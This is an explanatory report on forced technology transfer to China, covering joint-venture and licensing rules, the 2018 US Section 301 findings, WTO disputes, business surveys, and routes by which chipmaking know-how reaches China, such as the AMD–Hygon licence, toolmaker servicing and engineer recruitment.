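# Forced technology transfer and the leakage of AI and chip know-how to China

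## How market access is exchanged for technology

Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge from one organisation or country to another, through sale, licence, partnership, people, publication or theft. Most of it is ordinary commerce. Technology transfer is forced when a government requires it, or obtains it by pressure, as a condition of doing business in its market. Foreign firms and governments have accused China of this more than any other country. In 2018 the accusation became the core of the findings on which the United States based its tariffs on Chinese goods. It is also part of the argument for export controls on advanced chips and artificial intelligence (AI). These controls ban sales of listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign buyers, or require a licence for them.

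Much of the technology transferred in these deals is know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make something work, which people often never write down. An engineer can have the drawings for a gearbox and still not know why one production line makes good gearboxes and an apparent copy of it does not. People learn this slowly, by working next to someone who already knows. This is a large part of why the joint venture, a company that a foreign firm and a local partner own together, became the main means of technology transfer in China.

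*The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (2015), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis policy paper by Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, recounts that many developing countries imposed similar exchanges in the 1960s and 1970s. China's version grew out of its 1979 joint-venture law, which let foreigners invest alongside Chinese partners and required that any technology they contributed be advanced and suited to China's needs. In the 1980s, under Deng Xiaoping, China openly sought technology in return for market access, a policy officials described with a phrase that translates as "trading the market for technology". When it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, China promised to stop making technology transfer a precondition of access. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), a theoretical paper that applies its model to Chinese car ventures, says the requirement went from explicit to implicit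 that year. Most of the dispute since then has been about implicit requirements.

### Ownership, approvals and licences

The most detailed description of how China exchanges market access for technology is a March 2018 report by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR). The report came from an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR investigate and respond to unfair foreign trade practices. USTR was building a case against China, and many of the firms it relied on would not give their names. Readers can easily check the report's account of the written rules against the Chinese texts, but its account of what officials said in private is harder to check.

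The written rules begin with ownership. The Foreign Investment Catalogue, which Chinese ministries revised every few years, sorted industries by whether the government encouraged, restricted or prohibited foreign investment in them. For some industries it also required a joint venture or set a foreign equity cap, a legal limit on the share of a company that foreigners may own. A foreign firm in one of those industries could not build its own plant and keep its methods private there. It needed a Chinese partner, which would also have access to the plant.

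Two Chinese rules could together require foreign electric vehicle makers to transfer technology, although neither did so alone. Foreigners could own at most 50% of a company making cars in China, and the industry ministry would license an electric vehicle maker only if it could show "mastery" of the relevant technology. The 2009 version of the licensing rule required mastery of at least one of three core systems: the energy system (in practice the battery), the drive system or the control system. The 2017 version required mastery of the development and manufacture of the complete vehicle.

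Because of the ownership cap, only a joint venture can apply for the licence. To get it, the joint venture has to master the technology, so the foreign carmaker has to give its half-Chinese subsidiary enough of that technology to pass. China began to lift the caps in 2018 for cars and other industries. USTR called this change incremental, according to the FreightWaves article *USTR: China hasn't stopped unfair actions*.

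Approvals are the second lever, and a less transparent one. A foreign investor might need permission for the project, the joint-venture contract, the environmental impact and the product itself, from different offices at different levels of government, under vague rules that gave each office wide discretion. USTR's informants described officials who made technology transfer a condition of approval, but only orally. They also described expert panels that reviewed applications and could ask for formulas, designs or process details. By their account, the reviewers included people from competing Chinese firms or their research institutes, so a company could lose know-how before it had sold anything.

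The local partner often handled contact with officials, too. When the partner reported that the ministry wanted more technology in the venture, the foreign firm could not easily tell whether the request came from the ministry or from the partner itself.

The government still has leverage after it grants the permits. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* notes that Beijing-Hyundai, a joint venture founded in 2002, supplied most of Beijing's taxis, around 80,000 vehicles, between 2004 and 2015. A carmaker that hopes for business on that scale has a reason to keep the government satisfied for years.

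The third lever worked through licences, so it also reached companies that had never set up in China. Since 2002, the Regulations on the Administration of the Import and Export of Technologies (TIER) had governed contracts in which foreigners licensed technology to Chinese users. Two terms in the 2018 text mattered most.

One term made the foreign licensor liable for infringement. If a Chinese factory licensed a coating process, used it as the contract provided, and was sued by a third company for infringing its patent, TIER put the liability on the licensor. The other term gave any improvement to whichever party made it. Although the wording was neutral, most improvements would go to the factory, because it runs the process every day and the licensor doesn't. A related clause barred the licensor from forbidding the factory to improve the technology or use its improvements.

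USTR objected less to the content of these terms than to their being compulsory. Two Chinese companies signing the same licence under China's ordinary contract law could agree to split the risk or share the improvements, but a foreign licensor could not. USTR also complained that a Chinese partner could keep using the technology after the contract ended, and that the foreign patent holder could not stop it. European Union competition law similarly disfavours terms that give the licensor exclusive rights to every improvement, so a rule protecting the licensee's improvements is not unusual in itself. Applying it only to imported technology is harder to defend, and China deleted the disputed clauses in 2019.

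### "Forced" and "voluntary"

Chinese trade bodies reject the word "forced". In USTR's inquiry, business associations such as the China Chamber of International Commerce argued that no Chinese law compels a foreign company to hand over its technology. They said that companies that did so had negotiated the terms and signed because the deal was profitable.

USTR answered that officials can obtain technology from foreign firms without a written order because they control both ownership limits and permits. A firm that may not fully own its plant needs a partner, and a firm that needs several permits depends on officials' goodwill. USTR added that firms rarely complain because they fear losing their existing business.

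The two sides are partly talking about different things. A written legal duty is the easiest to establish, because one can read it. TIER's terms were duties of this sort, since the parties could not contract out of them, and the mastery rule came close to being one once the equity cap had determined who the applicant would be. To that extent the trade bodies overstated their case, but they were right that no Chinese statute in 2018 required foreign investors in general to surrender their technology.

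Most of the argument is about leverage created by the state. The rule may never mention technology, but it takes away the firm's alternatives, and an official or the local partner then uses the firm's weak position to obtain technology. Whether a given transfer counts as forced depends on what the firm would have agreed to if it had been free to enter the market alone, which the contract doesn't record.

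An ordinary hard bargain can look much like forced transfer to the negotiators. A big private customer tells a supplier to open its design files or lose the order. The supplier may resent it, but firms do this to each other in every country, and no government has cut the supplier off from other buyers. The distinction is less clear when the customer is state-owned. Theft involves no bargain. A hacker or a departing engineer who copies files may do more damage than any joint venture, but lifting every equity cap in China would not stop either of them, and counting theft as "forced transfer" makes it harder to decide what to do.

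Evidence on the middle ground is thin because, as Holmes and colleagues point out, the negotiations are secret, no single firm gains by going public, and keeping quiet is one of the conditions of entry. This helps explain why there are few open complaints, and it also makes the accusation hard for an outsider to check. Holmes and colleagues have "little doubt" that the deals they list were exchanges of technology for access, including BMW's arrival in 2003 and a General Electric venture to which the company transferred jet navigation technology. For cars, though, their evidence is that every newcomer entered through a 50-50 joint venture, which confirms the undisputed ownership rule but doesn't show what anyone asked BMW to hand over.

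### An invented example with two rivals

Even when each firm agrees freely to share its technology, the result can be bad for the firms as a group. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two foreign rivals have similar technology, and China admits only firms that share theirs with a local partner. Entering earns a firm 30 if it enters alone and 20 if both enter. Once either firm has shared its technology, a new Chinese competitor appears and costs each firm 25, including one that stayed out of China.

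| | B refuses | B shares |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −25, B gets 5 |
| **A shares** | A gets 5, B gets −25 | A gets −5, B gets −5 |

If B refuses, A gets 5 by sharing (30 minus 25) and 0 by refusing. If B shares, the Chinese competitor will emerge whatever A does, so A gets −5 by sharing (20 minus 25) and −25 by refusing. A does better by sharing in both cases. The same is true for B, so both share and end at −5, when they would have ended at 0 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm can escape it alone, but a rule from their home government requiring both to refuse would get them out of it.

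Whether A and B were forced depends on the baseline. If China owes them nothing, the alternative to the deal is no access at all, and each firm has lost 5 through a rivalry for which China is not to blame. If China owes them unconditional entry, which is roughly what it promised in 2001, then each should have earned 20 with no new competitor, and the condition has cost each of them 25. The trade bodies argue as if the first baseline were right, and USTR argues as if the second were. I doubt that more evidence about particular negotiations could settle which baseline is right.

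The example also assumes that the Chinese competitor hurts even a firm that never went to China. If the competitor can sell only at home, a firm that stays out loses nothing. So if B shares its technology, A does better to refuse and get 0 than to share too and get −5. One firm enters, the other stays out, and neither ends up below zero. Whether both firms are trapped into sharing at a loss therefore depends on whether the technology can leave China again, and there are some data on this.

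### What economists have measured

Holmes and colleagues looked at Chinese patents that a Chinese firm and a foreign partner owned jointly. Almost none had a foreign counterpart that named the Chinese firm. When Chinese firms outside joint ventures patented their inventions abroad, by contrast, the foreign patents did name them. The foreign partners seem to have sold rights to use their technology only in China. SAIC, General Motors' partner in Shanghai, could share the rights to a car model in China but could not export that model to the United States. The economists think this restriction explains why so many firms found the deal acceptable. They also expected some leakage into countries with looser patent enforcement, such as Brazil or India. Their evidence predates China becoming the world's largest car exporter, and patent data capture little of the know-how that firms can take abroad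 without registering it.

The patent work feeds into a model of the world economy, which *Quid Pro Quo* (2015) presents in full. The model centers on technology capital, the economists' term for ideas, inventions and designs that a company can use in many countries at once. A carmaker deciding how much to spend on a new design adds up what the design will earn in all its markets. A demand for a share of the technology hardly changes that total if it comes from a small country, but changes it a lot if it comes from China, which made up more than 30% of General Motors' worldwide sales by unit volume. Nobody can observe the size of these demands directly, so the economists estimated it by finding the transfer requirements that would have produced the investment flows in the data.

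They estimate that by 2010 the policy had left the stock of knowledge in advanced countries about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been, because firms that expected to give up part of the return invested less. They liken the policy to a tax that firms pay in technology instead of money. On this view, China had a strong incentive to impose it, with much to gain and little technology of its own to lose. Retaliation in kind would have achieved almost nothing, because China had so little technology to take. That argument is weaker now that Chinese firms lead in fields such as electric-car batteries.

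The paper gives two different definitions of a second estimate. According to the summary, more than half of all technology that Chinese firms owned in 2010 came from foreign firms. Elsewhere in the paper, the estimate is that foreign firms had transferred more than half of the technology they themselves owned in China. If foreign firms hold 100 units of technology in China and transfer 60 to Chinese firms that already have 200 of their own, the foreign firms have transferred more than half of their technology, but less than a quarter of the Chinese firms' technology came from abroad. A citation of "more than half" therefore needs to specify whose technology is meant. Either way, the figure is estimated from a model.

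Studies of individual firms measure technology transfer more directly, but they have to account for how foreign firms choose their partners. Jiang, Keller, Qiu and Ridley (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, used administrative data on joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007. They found that the Chinese firms chosen as partners were already larger, more productive and more likely to receive subsidies than other firms, so some of any later success would be due to these existing advantages. Taking this into account, they still found that technology moved to the joint venture and on to the Chinese parent, and that other Chinese firms in the same industry gained too.

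Cars allow a neater test, because many of the Chinese parents also make cars under their own brands, in competition with the joint venture. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) compares these models with foreign-brand ones across a wide range of quality measures. It tests whether a Chinese parent's cars have the same strengths and weaknesses as its partner's, such as strong engines and mediocre interiors, because selection could explain why its cars were good overall. The Chinese parents' cars do share their partners' strengths and weaknesses, more than one would expect without the ownership tie.

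The effect is real but too modest to support the idea that foreign partners were made to build the industry. Knowledge passing through the ownership tie accounts for 8.3% of the quality improvement in the affiliated domestic models between 2001 and 2014, relative to domestic models with no such tie. An earlier draft, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023), instead compared the policy with a world in which foreign carmakers could invest without restriction. It found that the policy raised the quality of affiliated models by 3.8 to 12.7% between 2007 and 2014 and their sales by 0.9 to 3.9%. These figures can't be compared directly with the published one, because they are gaps in level and the published figure is a share of an improvement.

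Bai and colleagues trace the spread of know-how to workers who moved between firms and to shared parts suppliers. A plant that a foreign carmaker owned outright would also buy parts from local suppliers with other customers and train engineers who later leave. So a fair amount of this know-how would probably have reached Chinese firms without a joint-venture rule. The 8.3% excludes whatever know-how reached all domestic carmakers equally, whether or not they had a foreign partner.

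*On the Estimation of Cross-Firm Productivity Spillovers with an Application to FDI* (2023) supports the same conclusion in another industry. It estimates a median spillover elasticity of 0.33 among Chinese makers of electrical machinery from 1998 to 2007, meaning that a firm becomes roughly a third of a percent more productive when its peers become 1% more productive. Foreign investment therefore helps firms that have no foreign investor. But the figure covers learning of every kind and doesn't show how much, if any, began with a demand from an official.

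Foreign partners shared their technology gradually. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* treats transfer as continuing for years after entry, with some firms holding back part of their technology. In its model, a firm that puts more weight on future profits keeps sharing for longer, and the paper gives SAIC's venture with Volkswagen as the likely real case. The two-firm example treated sharing as a single yes-or-no choice, but a real company can share a little, see what it gets in return, and then decide whether to share more.

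None of these studies covers advanced chips or AI, and the 8.3% effect in cars is no guide to the size of the effect in either. The firm-level data stop in 2007 for machinery and 2014 for cars, years before the controls on advanced chips. Bai and colleagues could make their comparison because car buyers can report on dozens of separate qualities. Chip processes have no similar public ratings, and a small gap in know-how can decide whether a chip factory produces anything it can sell. Foreign carmakers had to take a partner, whereas foreign chipmakers could own plants in China outright, so we could learn little about chipmakers from even a perfect estimate of the car rule's effect. A finished AI model is a file that someone can copy in full, and outsiders can learn from its answers without meeting the people who built it.

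## The 2018 US findings and the trade disputes that followed

USTR opened its Section 301 investigation on 18 August 2017, after a memorandum from President Trump. It held a public hearing and received about 70 written submissions, according to its *Section 301 Fact Sheet*, before publishing its findings on 22 March 2018.

The statute lets USTR act against a foreign practice that is "unjustifiable", meaning that it violates the international legal rights of the United States, or one that is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts US commerce. An unfair practice can be unreasonable without breaking any treaty. USTR based its findings on the second ground. The findings are therefore the US government's judgement under US law that China had behaved unfairly, and whether China had broken WTO rules remained a separate question.

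USTR concluded that Chinese officials used ownership limits and permits to pressure American companies into transferring technology, and that China's licensing rules discriminated against foreign owners of technology. It also concluded that the Chinese state directed and facilitated takeovers of American companies for their technology, and that it conducted or supported intrusions into American companies' computer networks.

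Of the four practices, only the pressure and the licensing rules fit the usual meaning of forced transfer. The best-known number from the investigation covers all four. A team of government officials estimated that China's policies cost the US economy at least $50 billion a year, but the fact sheet gives no method or breakdown, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from forced transfer.

The estimate of harm determined the size of the first tariffs. USTR proposed 25% duties on goods whose annual trade value matched the harm. The first two lists covered $34 billion and $16 billion of trade, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). A 25% duty on $50 billion of goods comes to $12.5 billion a year, so the harm matched the value of the goods taxed, not the duties on them. The tariffs lost any connection with the estimate after China retaliated, when the United States added a list worth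 $200 billion and then announced another worth $300 billion, part of which it never put into force.

Duties already covered about $250 billion of goods when USTR updated its findings in late 2018. USTR concluded that China "fundamentally has not altered" its practices, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases Updated Section 301 Report on China's Policies and Practices*.

### How many firms reported pressure

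Because few companies would speak openly, USTR used surveys by business associations to show how common the pressure was. In the US-China Business Council's 2017 survey, 19% of firms reported being asked to transfer technology in the past year. Of these firms, 67% said the request came from a Chinese company, 33% from the central government and 25% from a local government. The shares total more than 100% because some firms named more than one source.

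Multiplying the percentages shows that about 13% of all the firms had received a request from a Chinese company. Between 6% and 11% had received one from a government, depending on how many had received requests from both levels of government. The percentages don't separate ordinary bargaining by Chinese companies from requests that relied on an ownership cap.

USTR also cited a 2013 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China (AmCham China), in which 35% of 325 firms were concerned about de facto requirements to transfer technology. The figure measures concern, not how many firms had faced such requirements. A manager can worry after hearing what happened to a competitor, even if no one has made the same demand of their own firm, and a firm that handed over its technology years ago may have stopped worrying.

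The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China asked a question closer to the definition of forced transfer: whether companies had felt compelled to transfer technology to maintain market access. In its 2018 survey, 19% of respondents said they had, with more than 30% in certain sensitive industries. The next year the figure was 20% of 585 participants, up from 10% in 2017, according to TechNode's *China's tech transfer problem is growing, EU business group says* (2019). The rate was 30% in chemicals and petroleum and 28% in medical devices.

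Wu (2019), in *China needs to change, European firms say, but many doubt it will*, reported that 63% of the firms that had felt compelled to transfer technology said it had happened within the last two years. Those firms made up about 13% of all participants. The doubling since 2017 may partly reflect publicity, as news coverage of forced transfer may have led more managers to recognise it in their own contracts.

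Fear of retaliation probably lowers all these numbers, since officials might recognise even an anonymous answer from one of only three foreign companies in an industry. Surveys of firms in China also miss companies that refused the terms and never entered. However, firms with a grievance have more reason to fill in a lobby group's questionnaire, which could raise the numbers. Nobody has measured these biases. The surveys support the claim that a minority of firms, perhaps a tenth to a fifth, faced pressure or requests in the late 2010s, but they can't show how often an official made the demand.

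More recent surveys devote more space to other complaints. The business environment chapter of the US-China Business Council's *Member Survey 2026* (2026) has sections on tax enforcement, industrial policy, procurement, data rules and intellectual property, but none of the section headings mentions technology transfer. In AmCham China's *2026 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2026), 55% reported unfair treatment in market access as a concern, and 88% did in technology and research. AmCham China also found that a majority thought foreign and domestic companies received equal treatment in their own sectors.

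In the European Chamber's 2026 survey, 54% of European firms similarly reported missing business because of access restrictions and regulatory barriers, down nine points from a year earlier but up from 42% in 2019 (Huld 2026, *European Business in China*). These figures can't replace the older ones, because a firm shut out of hospital tenders loses sales but may keep all of its technology. The closest current complaint is about localisation, meaning pressure to make or develop products in China. Huld reports that 74% of information technology and telecoms firms found business harder, which the chamber attributes to strict localisation requirements. A company that moves its development work to China to keep its customers takes much of its know-how with it, even if nobody asked for it.

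### The cases at the WTO

In paragraph 7.3 of its 2001 WTO accession protocol, China promised that national and local authorities would not make investment approval conditional on performance requirements of any kind, such as transferring technology or conducting research in China. Under a related commitment, the parties to an investment would set the terms of any technology transfer. A city official who told an investor to share a design or lose a permit would break the promise, as would a published regulation with the same requirement.

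The United States never brought that accusation before a WTO panel. The case it filed in March 2018, DS542, concerned China's written rules on patents and licences. China IPR's *US Suspends IP Case Against China at the WTO. Quo Vadis Europa?* (2019) calls it a "very limited" challenge, covering discrimination in licensing and the treatment of patents contributed to joint ventures.

In June 2019 the United States asked the DS542 panel to suspend its work, and China agreed. The panel's notice, *China — Certain Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (WTO, 2019), explains that a panel loses its authority if its work stays suspended for more than twelve months. DS542 later lapsed this way without a ruling. *EU Initiates Consultations at the WTO on Chinese Global FRAND Rate Setting* (China IPR, 2025) describes the case as successfully prosecuted, which can only refer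 to China's deletion of the disputed clauses three months before the suspension.

The European Union's case, DS549, was broader. The EU filed it in June 2018 and extended it that December. In the extended request, *China — Certain Measures on the Transfer of Technology* (2019), the EU relied directly on paragraph 7.3. It pointed out that the joint-venture regulations required the authorities to examine and approve the technology a foreign partner contributed. It also challenged the mastery rule for electric vehicles and the requirements to set up a design institution in China and keep a database of drawings and technical specifications there.

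When the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) announced the wider case, it wrote that such requirements "force or induce" European companies to transfer technology. Inducement is easier to show than force, and paragraph 7.3 does not require proof that a company resisted. According to *EU Files WTO Case Against China Over IP Rights Protection* (New, 2018), a complainant may request a panel after 60 days of consultations. The EU has not requested one, and DS549 remains at the consultation stage.

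Only China's own case, DS543 against the American tariffs, produced a ruling. In *United States — Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China* (September 2020), the WTO panel found that the tariffs broke two basic rules because they singled out one member and exceeded the maximum rates the United States had agreed to. The United States had mainly relied on an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals, arguing that Americans consider theft and coercion wrong. The panel accepted that such standards could count as public morals, but found that the United States had not explained how taxing the particular goods on its lists would protect them.

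IELP Blog's *The Elephant in the Room* (2020), a commentary on trade law, criticizes the panel for never asking whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. The panel didn't ask because China had declined to suggest one. The panel also left out China's claim under Article 23 of the WTO's dispute rules, which forbids members to judge and punish violations on their own. That claim came closest to the question of whether the United States could use Section 301 in this way.

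USTR said in its response, *WTO Report on US Action Against China Shows Necessity for Reform*, that the panel "did not dispute the extensive evidence" of Chinese theft. This is true, but the panel could decide the case without testing that evidence, so its silence doesn't confirm the Section 301 findings. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, that body had lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019 because Washington was blocking appointments. The appeal has left the ruling without binding force.

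Unwritten pressure is hard to challenge at the WTO because it is hard to prove. A government that complains about a regulation can show the panel the text, but one that complains about a remark in a meeting has to prove what the official said and that the official spoke for the state. The best witness works for a company that still needs permits, and a WTO panel can ask for information but can't compel anyone to testify. Proving one remark would also establish only one incident, so a case against a general practice would need many companies to come forward. The EU did list "unpublished measures" among its targets, but its examples on joint ventures and electric vehicles all come from published rules.

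Governments have sometimes proved that an unwritten policy exists. In DS611, the EU challenged a Chinese policy of court orders that stopped patent owners from pursuing cases abroad. No document set out the policy, but in a report that the parties received in February 2025, the panel accepted that it existed (World Trade Scanner, 2025). Third World Network reported that in July 2025 the arbitrators who heard the appeal recommended that China change the measures found to break WTO rules. But the evidence in that case included court decisions, which lawyers could collect and compare, while a conversation about a permit leaves no such record.

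### What China changed

China has since repealed or amended most of the written rules in these complaints.

| Rule in force in early 2018 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| TIER's terms on liability and improvements | China deleted them in March 2019 |
| Joint venture's right to keep using licensed technology after the contract ends | China deleted it in March 2019 |
| Duty to contribute "advanced" technology to a joint venture | It ended in January 2020, when the Foreign Investment Law replaced the joint-venture law |
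| Electric vehicle makers' duty to show design and development capability | China dropped it in 2020 |
| 50% foreign equity cap for passenger cars | China ended it in January 2022 |

These changes probably explain why the EU has not pursued DS549 further. They also weaken China's ability to use ownership restrictions to press foreign companies for technology. In November 2024 China removed the last manufacturing industries from its national list of restrictions on foreign investors, so the law no longer requires a foreign manufacturer to have a Chinese partner.

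The Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, also forbids officials to force technology transfer by administrative means, which covers the spoken demands that USTR's informants had described. But it applies only to government bodies and their staff, and two thirds of the firms that reported requests in 2017 had named a Chinese company as a source. A firm that wants to use the law must also complain to the same state that issues its permits. A later European Chamber survey included a chart titled "Foreign Investment Law fails to stop compelled technology transfers". In the same survey, 72% of respondents considered Chinese firms at least as innovative as European ones, which suggests that demands may also decline because Chinese firms in many industries need less foreign technology.

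The Phase One trade agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, goes further on paper. In its technology chapter, each government promises not to require or pressure the other's companies, formally or informally, to transfer technology in return for approvals or other advantages. Transfers must be voluntary and on market terms. The chapter also bars either government from supporting investments abroad meant to acquire technology in industries that its own plans target, where this distorts trade.

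Complaints under the agreement go to progressively more senior officials of the two governments. If they can't agree, the complaining side may take measures of its own. The lack of an independent panel suits accusations about private conversations, because a company can give its account to its own government without facing a hearing, but no neutral body tests that account. Chow (2021), in *A New and Controversial Approach to Dispute Resolution*, sees the agreement as part of a wider American effort to take over the WTO's role in settling disputes.

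USTR's *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation*, published in May 2024, concluded that the tariffs had encouraged China to take steps towards eliminating some of the practices and had reduced some of the exposure of American firms, as summarised in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *USTR Published Sec. 301 Tariff Schedules*. It also found that China had not eliminated the problem. Both conclusions are plausible, but the effect of the tariffs is hard to isolate. China rewrote its rules while it faced two WTO cases and was negotiating with Washington, and it had its own reasons to attract investors. Any of these could have produced the same amendments.

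The review led to higher tariffs. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. to Continue Section 301 Tariffs, Adding or Increasing Tariffs* (2024) lists proposed increases from 25% to 100% on electric vehicles and to 25% on face masks. Protecting American carmakers from subsidised competition and securing a domestic supply of masks may be sensible aims, but they have little to do with whether Chinese officials ask foreign firms for their designs.

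In December 2025 USTR concluded a separate Section 301 investigation into China's drive to dominate the semiconductor industry, mainly in older types of chip. It found the practices unreasonable and announced a new tariff, set at 0% until June 2027. The tariff therefore added nothing at first to the 50% duty Chinese chips already faced under the earlier action. The complaint was mainly about state support and dependence on Chinese supply, which would concern the United States even if China had developed all the technology itself.

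### Europe considers conditions of its own

In March 2026 the European Commission proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act, which would attach conditions, including joint ventures with European partners and the sharing of know-how, to large foreign investments in industries such as batteries and electric vehicles. The act is aimed mainly at Chinese investors, since the conditions target industries in which one country dominates world production. Jens Eskelund, the European Chamber's president, said that European companies had spent 20 to 30 years transferring technology to China and that governments increasingly recognise its strategic value, according to Yicai Global's *EU Chamber Says Growing China-Europe Business Symmetry Offers Stronger Basis for Dialogue*.

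The proposal resembles the policy that the EU challenged in DS549. A Chinese battery maker that must take a European partner and license its processes to build a plant in Hungary would be in much the same position as a German carmaker in Shanghai in 2005. But the European conditions would be in a published statute, open to challenge in court, whereas the most serious accusations against China concern unwritten demands. China had also promised in paragraph 7.3 not to impose such conditions, and the EU has made no equivalent promise. The WTO's general agreement on investment measures restricts local-content rules but doesn't prohibit technology-transfer requirements.

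The complaint that China broke its word would still hold if the EU adopted the European proposal. But it would be hard for the EU to argue that trading market access for technology is unfair in itself while making the same trade. The United States could still argue this, but USTR would then have grounds to investigate the EU too, because a practice can be "unreasonable" under Section 301 without breaking any agreement.

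## How chip know-how reaches China and what export controls can stop

A modern processor goes through roughly a thousand manufacturing steps, and a fault in any of them can ruin it. If each step ruins 0.1% of the chips, only 37% still work at the end, compared with 90% if each step ruins 0.01%. Two factories with these results could have the same machines and chip design. The better one has better recipes, meaning the temperatures, gases and timings for each machine, and engineers who can trace a bad batch to the step that spoiled it. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and engineers raise it mainly by making a lot of chips and finding out what goes wrong.

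A chip factory, or fab, also depends on the companies that make its machines, whose engineers install, tune and repair them. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP about sales of chipmaking machines to China, concludes that fabs cannot keep their production lines competitive without a continuing relationship with these toolmakers. Know-how can therefore reach China through service visits as well as through licences, new employees and stolen files. Smuggled chips transfer less know-how, because a buyer can use a chip without learning much about how to make it.

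### Joint ventures and licences

In a 2017 US Commerce Department survey, 25 American chip companies with more than $25 billion in sales said they would have to form joint ventures and transfer intellectual property to keep their access to China. This is more direct evidence about chips than the general surveys of foreign firms, but it doesn't separate demands by officials from demands by customers. Chip plants had no equity cap like the one on cars, so the pressure can't have come from that.

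China had leverage because it was such a large market. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, estimated that American chip companies shipped 30 to 40% of their sales to China and about 25% to the United States (BIS 2023). Many of the chips shipped to China go into phones and computers that factories there assemble for export, so Chinese customers account for a smaller share of sales than the shipments suggest.

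In the best-known chip licence of the period, the American processor company AMD licensed its new Zen processor design in 2016 to a venture with Chinese investors, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zen is an x86 design, compatible with the software that runs on most PCs and servers, and AMD was restricted in who it could share x86 technology with. The partners therefore set up two companies. AMD controlled the first, HMC, which held the licensed technology and arranged the manufacturing. The Chinese side controlled the second, Hygon, which adapted the design and sold the chips.

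Hygon's first processor came out in 2018 and was nearly identical to AMD's server chip. Adapting the Linux operating system to it took fewer than 200 lines of new code. Hygon had replaced the standard encryption functions with Chinese ones. Reviewers who tested the chip in 2020 found that it matched AMD's in integer arithmetic but was slower in floating-point work. Because the venture paid an outside foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture the processor, Hygon's engineers learned how to modify a modern server processor but not how to make one.

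In June 2019 the Commerce Department put the venture on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. AMD's chief executive had already said that the deal would not extend to the next generation, Zen 2. The listing stopped further transfers, but Hygon kept the Zen technology it already had and has continued to release processors.

There is little sign that China forced AMD to license its Zen design. AMD was losing money, its partners agreed to pay it $293 million plus royalties, and it had permission from the US government to export the design. Access to Chinese server customers was surely part of the attraction, but AMD was short of cash and had good reason to license Zen to anyone who would pay. The deal looks like an ordinary sale that the US government later decided was a mistake.

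### Machines and the engineers who service them

Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the five leading chip toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. They are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China supplied 39% of the toolmakers' revenue, and state-owned companies accounted for most of that. The committee did not allege that any of the sales were illegal. Its total combines machines with servicing, so it doesn't show how much the toolmakers' engineers taught their customers.

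Since October 2022, American rules have also required US persons (citizens, permanent residents and American companies) to get a licence before supporting Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, even if they only service a machine the fab already owns. This restricts know-how that a ban on new machines would miss, such as an engineer's ability to work out why a machine has drifted out of calibration.

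The rule's weakness is that it covers only Americans. The committee found that no ally had comparable limits on supplying tools and services to restricted Chinese companies, so a Dutch or Japanese engineer can often do work that an American colleague can't.

Some of the customers also have close ties to the toolmakers' future competitors. An arm of Shenzhen's city government owns SwaySure and PST, two chipmakers that buy from all five toolmakers. It also owns SiCarrier, which is trying to build replacements for the toolmakers' machines. The committee expects the chipmakers to use their foreign machines to speed up SiCarrier's work. That prediction is plausible because engineers who have run a Lam etching machine for three years know a great deal about what a good etching machine has to do, and export controls can't remove that knowledge.

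### Hired engineers and stolen files

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a Brookings Institution policy paper (Khan and Flynn, 2020), attributes the progress of SMIC, China's largest foundry, partly to recruitment. It estimates that China hired perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry, and also cites the theft of Taiwanese intellectual property worth billions of dollars. *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment of the export controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a later Chinese recruitment programme, Qiming, which offered foreign and overseas Chinese experts in fields such as semiconductors signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000.

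Most of this hiring is legal. When a company recruits a process engineer for what they have learned over twenty years, customs officers have nothing to inspect.

Stealing a company's confidential files is a crime, but it can be hard to prove who was behind it. In 2016 the Taiwanese foundry UMC agreed to develop memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. Engineers who had left the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American memory maker, brought Micron's confidential files to UMC. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in a US federal court in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 the judge acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case.

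Export controls hit Jinhua much sooner. After the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in October 2018, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from its new plant, and its plans for mass production stalled. Jinhua also lost access to new American machines, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from losing the engineers. Still, the case suggests that even good documents are of limited use to a fab that can't get its machines installed and running.

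ASML disclosed another loss in its annual report for 2022, saying that an employee in China had misappropriated data about its technology. According to CSIS, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the employee later worked for Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that also designs AI chips.

Controls on technical data can help limit the loss of explicit knowledge, the kind people can write down. They require a company to get a licence before it sends listed drawings, software or specifications abroad, and they give prosecutors another charge when someone takes the files without a licence. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends tightening these controls because they reduce China's access to such knowledge.

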